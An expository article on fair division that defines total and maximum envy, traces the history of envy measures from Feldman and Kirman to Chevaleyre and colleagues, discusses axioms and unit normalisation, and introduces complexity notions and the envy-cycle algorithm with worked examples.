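# The degree of envy in fair division: measuring total envy and the difficulty of minimising it

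## Envy, welfare and hard problems: the background

Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who value them differently. The field draws on economics and computer science, and its applications range from divorce settlements to distributing jobs across a network of computers. Much of the recent work concerns indivisible goods, such as a piano, a flat or a seat on a course, each of which must go whole to one recipient.

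A division is envy-free if no recipient would rather have somebody else's share than her own. Lipton, Markakis and colleagues (2004), in *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, credit this common test of fairness to the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian. A cake that can be cut anywhere always has an envy-free division, but indivisible goods sometimes don't. Most researchers have responded by weakening the test. The best-known weaker version, envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), allows envy as long as removing a single good from the envied share would eliminate it. Others keep envy-freeness as an ideal and measure how far a division falls short of it, so that they can look for the division with the least envy. This second approach has had comparatively less attention, according to Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026), in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence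 of Items*.

### Goods, bundles and envy

The recipients are called agents, numbered 1 to $n$, and there are $m$ goods. An allocation $A = (A_1, \dots, A_n)$ gives each agent $i$ a possibly empty bundle $A_i$ of goods, and no good is in more than one bundle. An allocation is complete if every good is given to some agent, and partial otherwise.

Each agent has a valuation $v_i$, which assigns a number to every possible bundle, with the empty bundle worth zero. In its general form a valuation can be almost anything. A left shoe may be worth nothing without the right one, and a second piano may add nothing to the first. The price of this freedom is size: $m$ goods form $2^m$ bundles, so a general valuation of 20 goods is a list of over a million numbers. Most papers therefore assume additive valuations (some call them modular), in which a bundle is worth the sum of its parts:

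$$v_i(B) = \sum_{g \in B} v_i(g)$$

With additive utilities, 20 goods need only 20 numbers per agent. Additivity excludes cases like the shoes, which is a real limitation, but it makes the problems small enough to write down.

The pairwise envy of agent $i$ towards agent $j$ is the amount by which $i$ values $j$'s bundle above her own, or zero if she does not:

$$e_{ij}(A) = \max\{0,\; v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i)\}$$

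Only $i$'s valuation of the two bundles counts. Without the cut-off at zero, feeling much better off than one neighbour could cancel out an agent's envy of another. The envy matrix lists these numbers, with one row for each envious agent and one column for each agent envied. An allocation is envy-free if every entry is zero, that is, if $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j)$ for all $i$ and $j$.

A degree of envy is any single number computed from this matrix. There are many candidates, which Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2007), in *Reaching Envy-free States in Distributed Negotiation Settings*, organised into a three-level scheme. Two of them recur constantly, maximum envy and total envy:

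$$e_{\max}(A) = \max_{i,j} e_{ij}(A) \qquad\qquad e_{\text{total}}(A) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} e_{ij}(A)$$

They can come far apart. Suppose 100 agents all value a single good at 6, and one of them gets it. Maximum envy is 6, and would still be 6 with three agents or a thousand. Total envy is 99 times 6, or 594. (Anyone who turns to the 2007 paper should know that Chevaleyre and colleagues use the words "total envy" for something else, the difference $v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i)$ without the cut-off. Their name for the double sum above is the sum of the sums of positive envies.)

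The last quantity is utilitarian welfare, the sum of the values that agents place on their own bundles:

$$W(A) = \sum_i v_i(A_i)$$

### Why something has to force the goods out

When two agents both want a single good, whoever does not get it envies the other, so no complete allocation is envy-free. Giving the good to nobody removes the envy, because both agents then have empty bundles. Leaving every good unallocated does the same for any number of agents and goods, so the minimum envy over all allocations, including partial ones, is always zero and therefore uninformative.

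Ruling this out takes a further requirement, usually completeness. Another option is Pareto optimality, which means that no other allocation would make some agent better off without making another worse off. Chevaleyre and colleagues note that with two agents and one good, no allocation that meets either requirement is envy-free.

However, requiring completeness can create avoidable envy. Bredereck, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Efficient Envy-Free Partial Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, give the example of $n$ employees and $n+1$ identical laptops. Any complete allocation gives someone at least two laptops and someone else at most one. If each laptop is worth 1 to everyone, the minimum total envy is $n-1$. Giving each employee one laptop and leaving the spare unallocated removes all the envy but lowers welfare by one unit. Bredereck and colleagues therefore study milder requirements,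 such as allocating at least $t$ goods or giving each agent a bundle worth at least $t$ to her. Work on minimising envy has still mostly required completeness.

### Ann and Ben

With a single good, total envy is the sum of the values placed on it by everyone who doesn't get it, so giving it to the person who values it most both minimises envy and maximises welfare. With two goods, minimising envy and maximising welfare can require different allocations.

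Ann values good $g_1$ at 10 and good $g_2$ at 8. Ben values them at 3 and 2. Both valuations are additive. Each good can go to either person, which makes four complete allocations:

| Allocation | Ann's own value | Ben's own value | Utilitarian welfare | Ann's envy of Ben | Ben's envy of Ann | Total envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets both | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ann $g_1$, Ben $g_2$ | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
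| Ann $g_2$, Ben $g_1$ | 8 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben gets both | 0 | 5 | 5 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

No row has a total envy of zero, so there is no complete envy-free allocation here. Both people prefer $g_1$, and whoever doesn't get it envies the other. The least total envy is 1, in the second row. The highest welfare is 18, in the first row, where Ben gets nothing. Moving from the first row to the second cuts total envy from 5 to 1 but reduces welfare by a third.

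The table also shows that total envy can distinguish between allocations that both pass a weakened test. The second and third rows both satisfy EF1, since each person holds one good and removing it leaves nothing to envy, but the second row has a total envy of 1 and the third has 2.

That ranking assumes that a unit of value means the same thing to Ann and Ben. Whether an allocation is envy-free depends only on how each person compares the bundles by their own valuation, so it makes no difference if Ann counts in dollars and Ben in hundreds of dollars. Total envy is the sum of Ann's envy and Ben's, so the units matter. If we rescale both valuations so that each person's two goods sum to 1, Ann's values become 10/18 and 8/18, and Ben's become 3/5 and 2/5. The second row now has a total envy of 1/5 and the third row only 1/9, so their ranking reverses. The third row also now has the highest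 welfare of the four, about 1.04, so the two aims no longer conflict. Neither scale is the correct one. Utilitarian welfare also adds values across people, so it relies on the same assumption.

### Three tasks

Three computational tasks are easy to run together, and the subject depends on keeping them apart.

The existence question is whether an instance (a particular list of agents, goods and values) has a complete envy-free allocation. The instance with Ann and Ben does not have one.

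The threshold question asks whether, for a given number $k$, some complete allocation has a degree of envy of at most $k$. With total envy as the measure, the answer for Ann and Ben is no if $k = 0$ and yes if $k \geq 1$. In *The Cost and Complexity of Minimizing Envy in House Allocation*, Madathil, Misra and Sethia (2024) pose questions of this form for a setting where every agent receives one house, though their total envy counts how many others each agent envies and ignores by how much. They point out that asking for an envy-free allocation is the special case $k = 0$.

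The third task is to find an allocation with the minimum degree of envy. The output is an allocation, here "Ann $g_1$, Ben $g_2$", and its degree of envy, 1, instead of a yes or no.

Four allocations fit in a table, but with $n$ agents and $m$ goods there are $n^m$ complete allocations. For 100 agents and 1,000 goods, that is a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros. No computer could list them all, so minimising envy in large instances depends on whether there is a method that avoids checking every allocation.

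### What "hard" means

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the effort they require. Its main distinction is between problems that can be solved in polynomial time and those that can't. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps, even in the worst case, grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For an input of length 60, an algorithm whose number of steps is the square of the length takes 3,600 steps. If the number of steps is instead 2 to the power of the length, a machine doing a billion steps a second needs over 36 years. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time.

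"Length" here means the number of digits. An extra digit makes a value about ten times larger but the input only one symbol longer, so an algorithm whose running time grows with the values themselves is called pseudopolynomial rather than polynomial, even if it is quick when the values are small.

Computing the total envy of a given allocation is easy by this standard. With 100 agents there are 9,900 ordered pairs, each requiring sums over at most 1,000 goods, which a laptop can compute in moments. Finding a good allocation is harder, and the class NP describes this gap. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, meaning evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of searching for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one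 another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300, but checking a given list of names is routine. With additive valuations, the existence and threshold questions are both in NP, and the certificate is the allocation itself.

The class coNP is like NP, except that the "no" answers are the ones with checkable certificates. For example, "Does every complete allocation contain some envy?" is a coNP question, because a single envy-free allocation proves that the answer is "no". Minimising envy involves both classes. To show that the minimum total envy for Ann and Ben is 1, one has to give an allocation with total envy 1, which is an NP matter, and prove that no allocation has less, which is a coNP matter. In a large instance, there is no obvious short proof that no allocation has less envy.

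Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. For example, swapping "friends" and "not friends" throughout Fortnow's network turns the search for 300 mutual friends into a search for 300 people no two of whom are friends. A fast method for the second problem would therefore give a fast method for the first. Setting $k = 0$ likewise reduces the existence question to the threshold question.

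A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* traces the first proof that a problem is NP-complete to Stephen Cook in 1971 and, independently, Leonid Levin in 1973. The problem was to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Tens of thousands of problems are now known to be NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all of them, and P would equal NP. Almost nobody expects this, but the question was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow did not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Claims that a problem has no fast algorithm therefore usually include the condition "unless P = NP".

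Some problems seem to lie beyond NP, and one way to place them is to imagine help. An oracle for NP is a hypothetical device that gives the correct answer to any NP question in a single step. With one, finding the minimum is straightforward, at least when the valuations are additive and the values are whole numbers. Total envy between Ann and Ben cannot exceed 23, Ann's 18 plus Ben's 5. Ask whether some allocation has total envy of at most 11, then 5, then 2, then 0, then 1. The answers are yes, yes, yes, no, yes, so the minimum is 1. Each question halves the range, so the number of questions grows only with the number of digits. A few more recover the allocation. Can Ann have $g_1$ with total envy still at most 1? Yes. Can she have $g_2$ as well? No, so it goes to Ben. (The word has a second use in this literature. Lipton and colleagues let an algorithm query an oracle for the value of any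 bundle, which spares it from reading a list of $2^m$ numbers.)

When the exact minimum is too hard to compute, an algorithm may still come close to it. An algorithm has approximation factor $r$ if its answer is never more than $r$ times the minimum. For Ann and Ben, the allocation in the third row of the table is within a factor of 2 of the minimum, and the one in the first row is within a factor of 5. Envy is awkward to approximate this way because its minimum can be zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. An algorithm with any approximation factor must therefore find an envy-free allocation whenever one exists.

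A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) is a method that, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, gets within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the optimum in polynomial time. The running time may grow rapidly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For example, it can be $m^{1/\varepsilon}$, which is $m^{10}$ for an error of 10% and $m^{100}$ for an error of 1%. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) avoids this because its running time is also polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

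The other way to cope with hardness is to look for algorithms that are fast when some parameter $k$ of the instance is small, perhaps the number of agents or the amount of envy one will tolerate. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k)$ times a polynomial in the input length, where $f$ may grow arbitrarily fast but the degree of the polynomial does not depend on $k$. With $k = 10$ and an input of length 1,000, a running time of $2^k$ times the length is about a million steps, while the length to the power $k$ is $10^{30}$. A proof that a problem is W[1]-hard for a given parameter is strong evidence that no FPT algorithm exists for that parameter.

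## From counting envious pairs to a three-level measure, 1974 to 2017

Envy-freeness began as a yes-or-no test, which Foley proposed in 1967. In this literature, to "envy" someone is simply to prefer her bundle to one's own, whether or not one feels resentment. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of the economics of fairness, mentions that the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had written a few pages on the test before Foley, having developed it in conversations with the physicist Ehrenfest.

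Economists in the 1970s mostly considered goods that can be divided into any quantity, such as flour or land. An equal split of such goods is always envy-free, though usually inefficient. Under standard assumptions an allocation can be both envy-free and efficient. If everyone has the same budget and buys at market prices, each person could have afforded anyone else's bundle but chose not to buy it. Varian showed in 1974 that an envy-free and efficient allocation may not exist when preferences are not convex (roughly, when people dislike mixtures). The problem is more serious when people also produce the goods and some are more productive than others. When no such allocation exists, the yes-or-no test for envy gives no guidance about which efficient allocation to choose. Thomson points out that a ranking based on this test has only two classes, allocations without envy and allocations with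 some.

### Feldman and Kirman's measures

Ranking allocations by how much envy they contain goes back at least to Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman's "Fairness and Envy" (1974), as Fleurbaey notes in *To Envy or To Be Envied?* (2008). "Fairness and Envy" also shows that trade can lead to envy even when everyone starts with an equal share of everything. If three or more people trade until no group could do better by taking its equal shares and trading only among its own members, some may still envy others.

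Feldman and Kirman proposed three ways to measure the envy. In the notation used here, they are the number of envious pairs,

$$\#\{(i,j) : v_i(A_j) > v_i(A_i)\},$$

the signed sum, in which feeling better off than somebody counts as negative envy,

$$\sum_i \sum_j \big(v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i)\big),$$

and the same sum with negative terms set to zero, which is total envy.

They also allowed the sums to carry weights, so that some people's envy could count for more than others'.

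The three behave differently in the example of Ann and Ben, where Ann values $g_1$ at 10 and $g_2$ at 8, and Ben values them at 3 and 2.

| Allocation | Envious pairs | Signed sum | Total envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets both | 1 | −13 | 5 |
| Ann $g_1$, Ben $g_2$ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ann $g_2$, Ben $g_1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben gets both | 1 | 13 | 18 |

Exactly one person envies the other in every row, so counting envious pairs cannot distinguish the rows, even though the amount of envy ranges from 1 to 18. Fleurbaey makes this criticism of every measure that records only who envies whom. Such a measure can also rank one case of enormous envy as better than two cases of tiny envy, and he calls it "quite unjustifiable" to discard information about the size of envy when it is available.

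More strangely, the signed sum is lowest in the first row, where Ben gets nothing, because Ann's satisfaction at being 18 ahead outweighs Ben's envy of 5. With additive valuations, minimising the signed sum over complete allocations is the same as maximising utilitarian welfare. Feldman and Kirman saw this problem and introduced the cut-off at zero to remove such compensation. *An axiomatic approach to the measurement of envy* (Bosmans and Öztürk, 2017) quotes their remark that the signed measure lets "the misfortune of those below him" make up for a person's own envy, which they thought might not seem natural.

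Bosmans and Öztürk also describe the opposite variant, in which being ahead adds to inequity. Adding up the absolute differences gives 23, 3, 3 and 23 for the four rows. With two people, this variant always gives an allocation the same score as the one in which they swap bundles, because swapping only reverses the signs of the differences. It therefore measures how unequal the bundles look to their owners, not envy, and even an envy-free allocation can score badly.

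Feldman and Kirman asked whether criteria like these spread welfare evenly. Thomson reports that the answer may be disappointing, and finds this unsurprising because these measures are sums. For example, total envy is 594 both when ninety-nine people each envy one other person by 6 and when a single person envies one other by 594.

In 1976 Varian used counting for a different purpose, to define "the worst-off person" without comparing anyone's happiness. She is a person nobody envies, and he proposed that society minimise the number of people she envies. Feldman and Kirman, and Varian independently, had shown that at any efficient allocation at least one person envies nobody and at least one person is envied by nobody. If everyone envied someone, we could start with any person and keep moving to someone the current person envies. With finitely many people, we would eventually return to someone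 already on the path, forming a loop. Giving each person in the loop the bundle she envies would make all of them better off and affect nobody else, so the allocation would not be efficient. Tracing the envy backwards proves the other half.

A count of pairs also ignores how the envy is distributed. Among four people, there are three envious pairs whether three of them envy the fourth or one of them envies the other three. Kotaro Suzumura's ranking of 1983, which Fleurbaey describes as very natural, counts how many others each person envies, then compares allocations by the largest of these numbers, then the next largest, and so on. It ranks the first case higher because nobody in it envies more than one person. T. E. Daniel had proposed another criterion based on each individual's position in 1975, that each person should envy exactly as many people as envy her. Fleurbaey objects that if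 the only balanced allocation has everybody envying everybody, an unbalanced one with much less envy might be better.

### Envy as a shrinking factor

Calculating total envy requires numbers for how much each person values each bundle. Economists are usually reluctant to assume more than that people can rank the bundles, and two later proposals measure the intensity of envy without such numbers.

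Chaudhuri's 1986 measure starts from a question that a person can answer by comparing bundles. If $i$ envies $j$, by what factor $\lambda_{ij}$ would $j$'s bundle have to shrink before $i$ no longer preferred it to her own? If the answer is four fifths, the envy is $1/0.8 - 1 = 0.25$. In the form that Bosmans and Öztürk give, the envy of the whole society is

$$\sum_i \sum_j \max\Big\{\frac{1}{\lambda_{ij}} - 1,\; 0\Big\}.$$

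The measure uses a new yardstick, but it sums over pairs and cuts off at zero as total envy does. Chaudhuri also related it to rankings based on income inequality, for the case where everybody has the same preferences and scaling two bundles by the same factor never changes which one people prefer.

Bosmans and Öztürk object that the choice of which bundle to scale is arbitrary. One could just as well ask how much $i$'s own bundle would have to grow, and they show that the two procedures can rank the same two situations in opposite ways. A more basic problem is that indivisible goods, such as a piano, cannot be scaled down to a fraction.

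The formula still makes sense with additive valuations, if one is willing to pretend that goods can shrink. It then equals pairwise envy divided by the value that the envious person places on her own bundle:

$$\frac{v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i)}{v_i(A_i)}$$

When Ben has $g_2$, his envy is 1/2, and when Ann has $g_2$, hers is 2/8, or 1/4. By this measure, giving Ann $g_2$ and Ben $g_1$ is the better allocation, whatever units they use. A drawback is that an envious person with nothing has infinite envy. If several people want a single good, every complete allocation is infinitely bad, so the measure provides no reason to give the good to the person who wants it most.

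In *A Refinement And Extension Of The No-Envy Concept* (1990), Diamantaras and Thomson use the same scaling but look only at the worst pair. They search the efficient allocations for the largest factor $\lambda$ such that everybody likes her own bundle at least as much as $\lambda$ times anybody else's. A factor of 0.9 means that all envy would disappear if the envied bundles shrank by a tenth. A factor of 1.2 means that nobody would envy another person's bundle even if it were a fifth larger. The method therefore selects among envy-free allocations when there are many and finds the allocation closest to envy-free when there are none. Total envy cannot distinguish between envy-free allocations, since it is zero for all of them. Thomson also thinks that minimising the worst case is more likely to distribute unavoidable envy fairly than minimising a sum.

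This use of negative envy avoids Feldman and Kirman's difficulty. The margin by which people prefer their own bundles matters, but one person's large margin can't offset another's envy, because only the worst pair counts.

### Three levels

By the 2000s there were many measures of envy but no common way to describe them. Chevaleyre and colleagues supplied one in 2007. They were studying software agents that exchange goods, with side payments, and wanted to track the level of envy during a negotiation that might have to stop early. They proposed building the degree of envy in three steps, first between two agents, then for one agent, and then for the society.

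Between two agents, the choice is whether to keep the sign. Write $u_i(j)$ for the utility that agent $i$ would have in $j$'s position, which is the value to $i$ of $j$'s bundle minus whatever $j$ has paid. Then

$$e^{\text{tot}}(i,j) = u_i(j) - u_i(i), \qquad e^{\text{pos}}(i,j) = \max\{e^{\text{tot}}(i,j),\, 0\}.$$

If no money changes hands, $e^{\text{pos}}(i,j)$ equals the pairwise envy $e_{ij}$. Chevaleyre and colleagues thought the positive version was closer to what people mean by envy, but said the signed version could be justified if agents ought to be able to compensate for their envy.

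For one agent there are three options. The crudest records only whether she envies anyone:

$$e^{0\text{-}1,\text{pos}}(i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e^{\text{pos}}(i,j) \neq 0 \text{ for some } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The others take her worst envy or add up all her envies, and both work with either version of envy between two agents:

$$e^{\max,\text{op}}(i) = \max_j e^{\text{op}}(i,j), \qquad e^{\text{sum},\text{op}}(i) = \sum_j e^{\text{op}}(i,j), \qquad \text{op} \in \{\text{pos}, \text{tot}\}$$

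The society's envy is again a maximum or a sum, now taken over the agents. The maximum depends only on the most envious agent, while the sum includes every agent's envy. An average gives the same ranking as the sum when the number of agents is fixed. The labels are read from right to left, so $e^{\text{sum},\max,\text{pos}}$ takes positive envies, finds each agent's largest, and adds these up.

Chevaleyre and colleagues chose two of these measures. They chose the number of envious agents, $e^{\text{sum},0\text{-}1,\text{pos}}$, because it gives a good picture of how widespread envy is, and the sum of the sums of positive envies, $e^{\text{sum},\text{sum},\text{pos}}$, because it reflects the overall magnitude of envy, which the first measure does not capture. This justification is modest, and they acknowledged that the choice mostly depends on what one wants to study.

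They did impose one firm condition, that the degree of envy should be zero or less if and only if the allocation is envy-free. They held that this excludes every measure based on the signed difference, but at least one satisfies it. The signed sum fails because it is −13 when Ann gets both goods, even though Ben envies her. The largest of the agents' signed sums also fails, because an agent who is 3 behind one neighbour and 5 ahead of another envies the first but has a signed sum of −2. But the largest signed difference over all pairs, $e^{\max,\max,\text{tot}}$, is zero or less exactly when nobody envies anybody, so it satisfies the condition.

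### Raw and Boolean entries

The 2007 measures could not express Feldman and Kirman's original count of envious pairs, because the yes-or-no option applied to a whole agent. *Distributed Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (2017), by Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, applies this option to each pair instead. It starts from the envy matrix and uses each entry either raw, as an amount, or Boolean, as 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. It drops signed envy. Two choices at each of three levels give eight measures, which the labels sum, max, raw and Boolean describe completely.

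Most earlier proposals based on differences in value are among the eight. Feldman and Kirman's count is sum-sum-Boolean, and their positive sum is sum-sum-raw. Maximum envy, which Lipton and colleagues set out to minimise in 2004, is max-max-raw. Chevaleyre and colleagues also identify the measures used by Brams and co-authors (the total number of envies and the largest number felt by any individual) and by Netzer and co-authors (maximum envy and the sum of each agent's worst envy). The two kinds that do not fit are measures that include negative envy and measures based on ratios of values, which other researchers have preferred for work on approximation.

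A small example shows how the eight can differ. Ann, Ben and Cat share four goods, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$. Ann values them at 5, 3, 2 and 2. Ben wants only $p$ and Cat wants only $s$. In both allocations below, Ben and Cat get what they want and envy nobody.

- In allocation X, Ann gets $r$, Ben gets $p$, and Cat gets $q$ and $s$. Ann values her own bundle at 2 and each of the others at 5, so she envies two people by 3 each.
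- In allocation Y, Ann gets $q$, Ben gets $p$ and $r$, and Cat gets $s$. Ann values the bundles at 3, 7 and 2, so she envies only Ben, by 4.

| Over the society | Over one agent's envies | Entries | What it measures | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum | sum | raw | total envy | 6 | 4 |
| sum | sum | Boolean | envious pairs | 2 | 1 |
| sum | max | raw | each agent's worst envy, added up | 3 | 4 |
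| sum | max | Boolean | envious agents | 1 | 1 |
| max | sum | raw | all the envy of the most envious agent | 6 | 4 |
| max | sum | Boolean | most people that any one agent envies | 2 | 1 |
| max | max | raw | maximum envy | 3 | 4 |
| max | max | Boolean | whether there is any envy | 1 | 1 |

Total envy favours Y and maximum envy favours X. Neither is making a mistake. Someone who thinks that Ann's complaint against Cat is a second grievance on top of her complaint against Ben will add the two, and someone who thinks that what matters is how far Ann is behind the best-treated person will not. (Both allocations are avoidable, as it happens. If Ann gets $q$ and $r$, Ben gets $p$ and Cat gets $s$, there is no envy.)

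Max-max-Boolean, in the last row, is 0 for an envy-free allocation and 1 for any other. Chevaleyre and colleagues call it degenerate, since it is the same as Foley's yes-or-no test.

### Four axioms

Chevaleyre and colleagues set out what any reasonable measure should satisfy instead of defending one of the eight. Their basic requirement is that a measure be "proper", meaning that one can compute it from the envy matrix alone. This excludes ratios. An agent who values her own bundle at 1 and her neighbour's at 2 has the same entry in the matrix as an agent who values them at 101 and 102, but the ratios are 2 and about 1.01. They then add four axioms.

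*Discernibility* requires the degree of envy to be zero if and only if every entry of the matrix is zero. It rules out measures with a tolerance, such as the number of agents who envy somebody by more than 5, because an allocation where many agents envy somebody by 4, and none by more, would score the same as an envy-free one.

*Dominance* means that if every entry rises or stays the same, the degree of envy can't fall. One plausible measure, the average size of the envies that exist, violates this condition. Adding an envy of 1 to a single envy of 10 lowers the average from 10 to 5.5, even though nobody has become less envious. Dominance also bears on the argument about balance. Fleurbaey compares a circle of four people who each envy the next with the same circle after one envy is removed. One of the formulas he tries, which gives heavy weight to symmetry, ranks the full circle as better,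 which violates dominance. Ruling out such formulas seems well justified if the aim is to reduce envy, and Fleurbaey himself finds it reasonable to think that removing a one-way envy is always an improvement. But someone who cares about balance for its own sake needs a different kind of measure.

*Source anonymity* means that exchanging the rows of the matrix makes no difference, so everybody's envy counts equally. This excludes Feldman and Kirman's weighted sums unless the weights are equal, as well as any rule that gives priority to, for example, the longest-serving employees' complaints.

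*Target anonymity* is the corresponding condition on whom people envy. Rearranging the entries within a single row must not change the degree of envy, so it matters how many people an agent envies and by how much, but not who they are. For example, if three people each envy somebody by 1, the degree of envy has to be the same whether they all envy the same person or three different people. One might well think these cases different, since in the first, taking something from one over-favoured person might be enough to end the envy. Fleurbaey studies a measure that does distinguish them. It adds up how much one would have to take from each person before nobody envied her. If one unit is enough for each envied person, the result is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. Chevaleyre and colleagues mention a weaker axiom that allows only whole columns to change places, which a measure like Fleurbaey's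 could satisfy.

All eight measures, including the degenerate one, satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms define a class of measures but don't help choose among these eight. The 2017 paper uses them in a hardness result about reducing envy through negotiation, which holds for every proper measure that satisfies discernibility and is computable in polynomial time.

### An argument for adding

Bosmans and Öztürk choose a measure using an axiom they call decomposability. It comes from the study of income inequality, where researchers often separate a country's inequality into the part within its regions and the part between them. Applied to envy, the axiom requires that, for any division of the population into two groups, total envy equals the envy within each group plus the envy that members of each group feel towards members of the other.

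A decomposable measure must be a sum over pairs of people. The population can be split in two, and the groups split again, until each contains one person. No envy is then left within groups, and the same splitting breaks the envy between groups into one term for each ordered pair. Bosmans and Öztürk prove that a measure that is zero for envy-free allocations and positive for all others is decomposable if and only if it has this form. It follows that negative envy does not count towards the total.

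Of the eight measures, only the number of envious pairs and total envy pass. The number of envious agents fails in allocation X above. If Ann and Ben form one group and Cat another, Ann's envy of Ben makes one envious agent within the first group and her envy of Cat makes one between the groups, but there is only one envious agent in total. A further axiom, betweenness, eliminates the number of envious pairs and leaves only total envy. It requires measured envy to fall when, in the envious person's eyes, their own bundle improves or the envied person's bundle gets worse, but the number of pairs stays the same until the envy disappears.

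Bosmans and Öztürk work with divisible goods, but the splitting argument concerns only how the pairs combine, so it also applies to indivisible goods such as pianos. The weak point is decomposability, which implies that one more unit of envy adds the same amount whether it falls on someone who envied nobody before or on someone who already envied everyone else. Anybody who thinks envy is worse when one person has all of it will reject the axiom, and total envy with it. Bosmans and Öztürk acknowledge that other economists have proposed measures without this property, and they sketch a more general approach that takes separate account of each individual's overall envy.

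### Whose units?

None of these axioms addresses the fact that total envy depends on the units in which values are expressed. Suppose both of Ben's values are multiplied by 10, so that he values $g_1$ at 30 and $g_2$ at 20. His preferences are the same as before, but the total envy of "Ann $g_1$, Ben $g_2$" rises from 1 to 10, while that of "Ann $g_2$, Ben $g_1$" stays at 2. The second allocation now has the lower total envy, so minimising total envy gives Ben the good he prefers. If people report their own values, Ben therefore has a good reason to report large ones.

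Source anonymity gives Ben's row of the matrix the same weight as Ann's, but it does not ensure that the two rows are in the same units. Maximum envy has the same problem, since finding the largest entry involves comparing Ann's envy with Ben's. Of the eight measures, only the Boolean ones avoid it, because they ignore amounts. Bosmans and Öztürk count the need for such numerical information as a shortcoming of Feldman and Kirman's sums, and economists who share their view would say that total envy is meaningless until somebody explains where the numbers come from.

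One explanation is that the numbers measure money. In the framework of Chevaleyre and colleagues, an agent's utility is the value of her bundle minus what she has paid, so a value of 30 means that she would give up 30 units of money for the good. Ben's larger numbers then mean that he would actually pay more, and it makes sense for the allocation to respond. Fleurbaey also measures envy in money, as the smallest transfer that would stop one person from envying another, and argues that rankings based on such transfers are preferable to those that only count envies. This seems the best answer where people can pay, but it treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, so a rich person's envy tends to count for more than a poor person's. It is also hard to apply to goods that institutions deliberately keep out of markets, such as places at a school.

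The other common reply is to normalise, which means dividing each person's values by the value she places on all the goods together. This deals with the example completely. Multiplying Ben's values by 10 also multiplies his total by 10, and his normalised values stay at 3/5 and 2/5. Normalised envy also has a concrete meaning, which one can get from a variant of Bosmans and Öztürk's measure. Instead of scaling bundles, the variant adds an equal quantity of every good to a fixed reference bundle until the person likes the result as much as the bundle under evaluation. The quantity needed is the value of that bundle, and envy depends on the difference between two such quantities. If valuations are additive and there is one unit of each good, the difference is

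$$\frac{v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i)}{v_i(\text{all goods})},$$

which is normalised pairwise envy. Ben's envy when he has $g_2$ is 1/5, because an extra fifth of everything would bring him level with Ann. So normalising amounts to measuring everybody's envy in slices of the same collection of goods.

But a good's share of a person's total value depends on what else is in the collection. With only the two original goods, normalising moves the minimum from "Ann $g_1$, Ben $g_2$" to "Ann $g_2$, Ben $g_1$". Suppose we add two identical concert tickets, each worth 20 to both Ann and Ben. Giving both tickets to one person would make the other very envious, so the best allocation gives them one each, which leaves the unnormalised envy over $g_1$ and $g_2$ unchanged. But the tickets raise Ann's total from 18 to 58 and Ben's from 5 to 45. Normalised total envy is now 1/45 if Ann gets $g_1$ and Ben gets $g_2$,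 and 2/58, or 1/29, if they get them the other way round. Adding the tickets has therefore switched the minimum back, even though they cause no envy themselves when split evenly.

Normalising also gives everyone the same total to distribute, whether they badly need the goods or are only mildly interested in them. This can be sensible. For example, a university that gives each student 100 points to bid for courses might want every student to have an equal say. But this is a decision about how much each person's claims should count, and someone has to make it before adding up the envy.

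## Minimum envy as a computational problem, 2004 to 2009

The economists who proposed measures of envy did not say how to find the allocation that minimises envy by those measures. In 2004 Lipton and colleagues studied this problem for maximum envy. They found a fast procedure that always keeps maximum envy fairly small, and proved that minimising it is hard in almost every sense. Most of what they proved also applies to total envy.

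### The envy-cycle algorithm

The guarantee depends on how much a single good can matter. Let

$$\alpha = \max_{i,\,S,\,g}\; \big( v_i(S \cup \{g\}) - v_i(S) \big),$$

the most that one extra good $g$ can add to the value of any bundle $S$ for any agent $i$. With additive valuations, $\alpha$ is simply the highest value that anybody places on a single good. Lipton and colleagues proved that there is always a complete allocation with maximum envy of at most $\alpha$, as long as an extra good never makes a bundle worse. Dall'Aglio and Hill had earlier shown, for additive valuations, a bound that grows like $\alpha n^{3/2}$, which for 100 agents is in the region of $1{,}000\alpha$. Nobody can improve on $\alpha$ in general, because when two people want a single good, one of them will envy the other by its full value.

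The procedure that achieves the bound allocates the goods one at a time, in any order. Before allocating each good, it draws an arrow from every agent to everyone she envies. If the arrows form a cycle, each agent in the cycle takes the bundle of the agent she points to, and the procedure repeats this until no cycles remain. At least one agent is then envied by nobody, and she gets the next good. Feldman, Kirman and Varian had used the same cycles in the 1970s to prove facts about efficient allocations.

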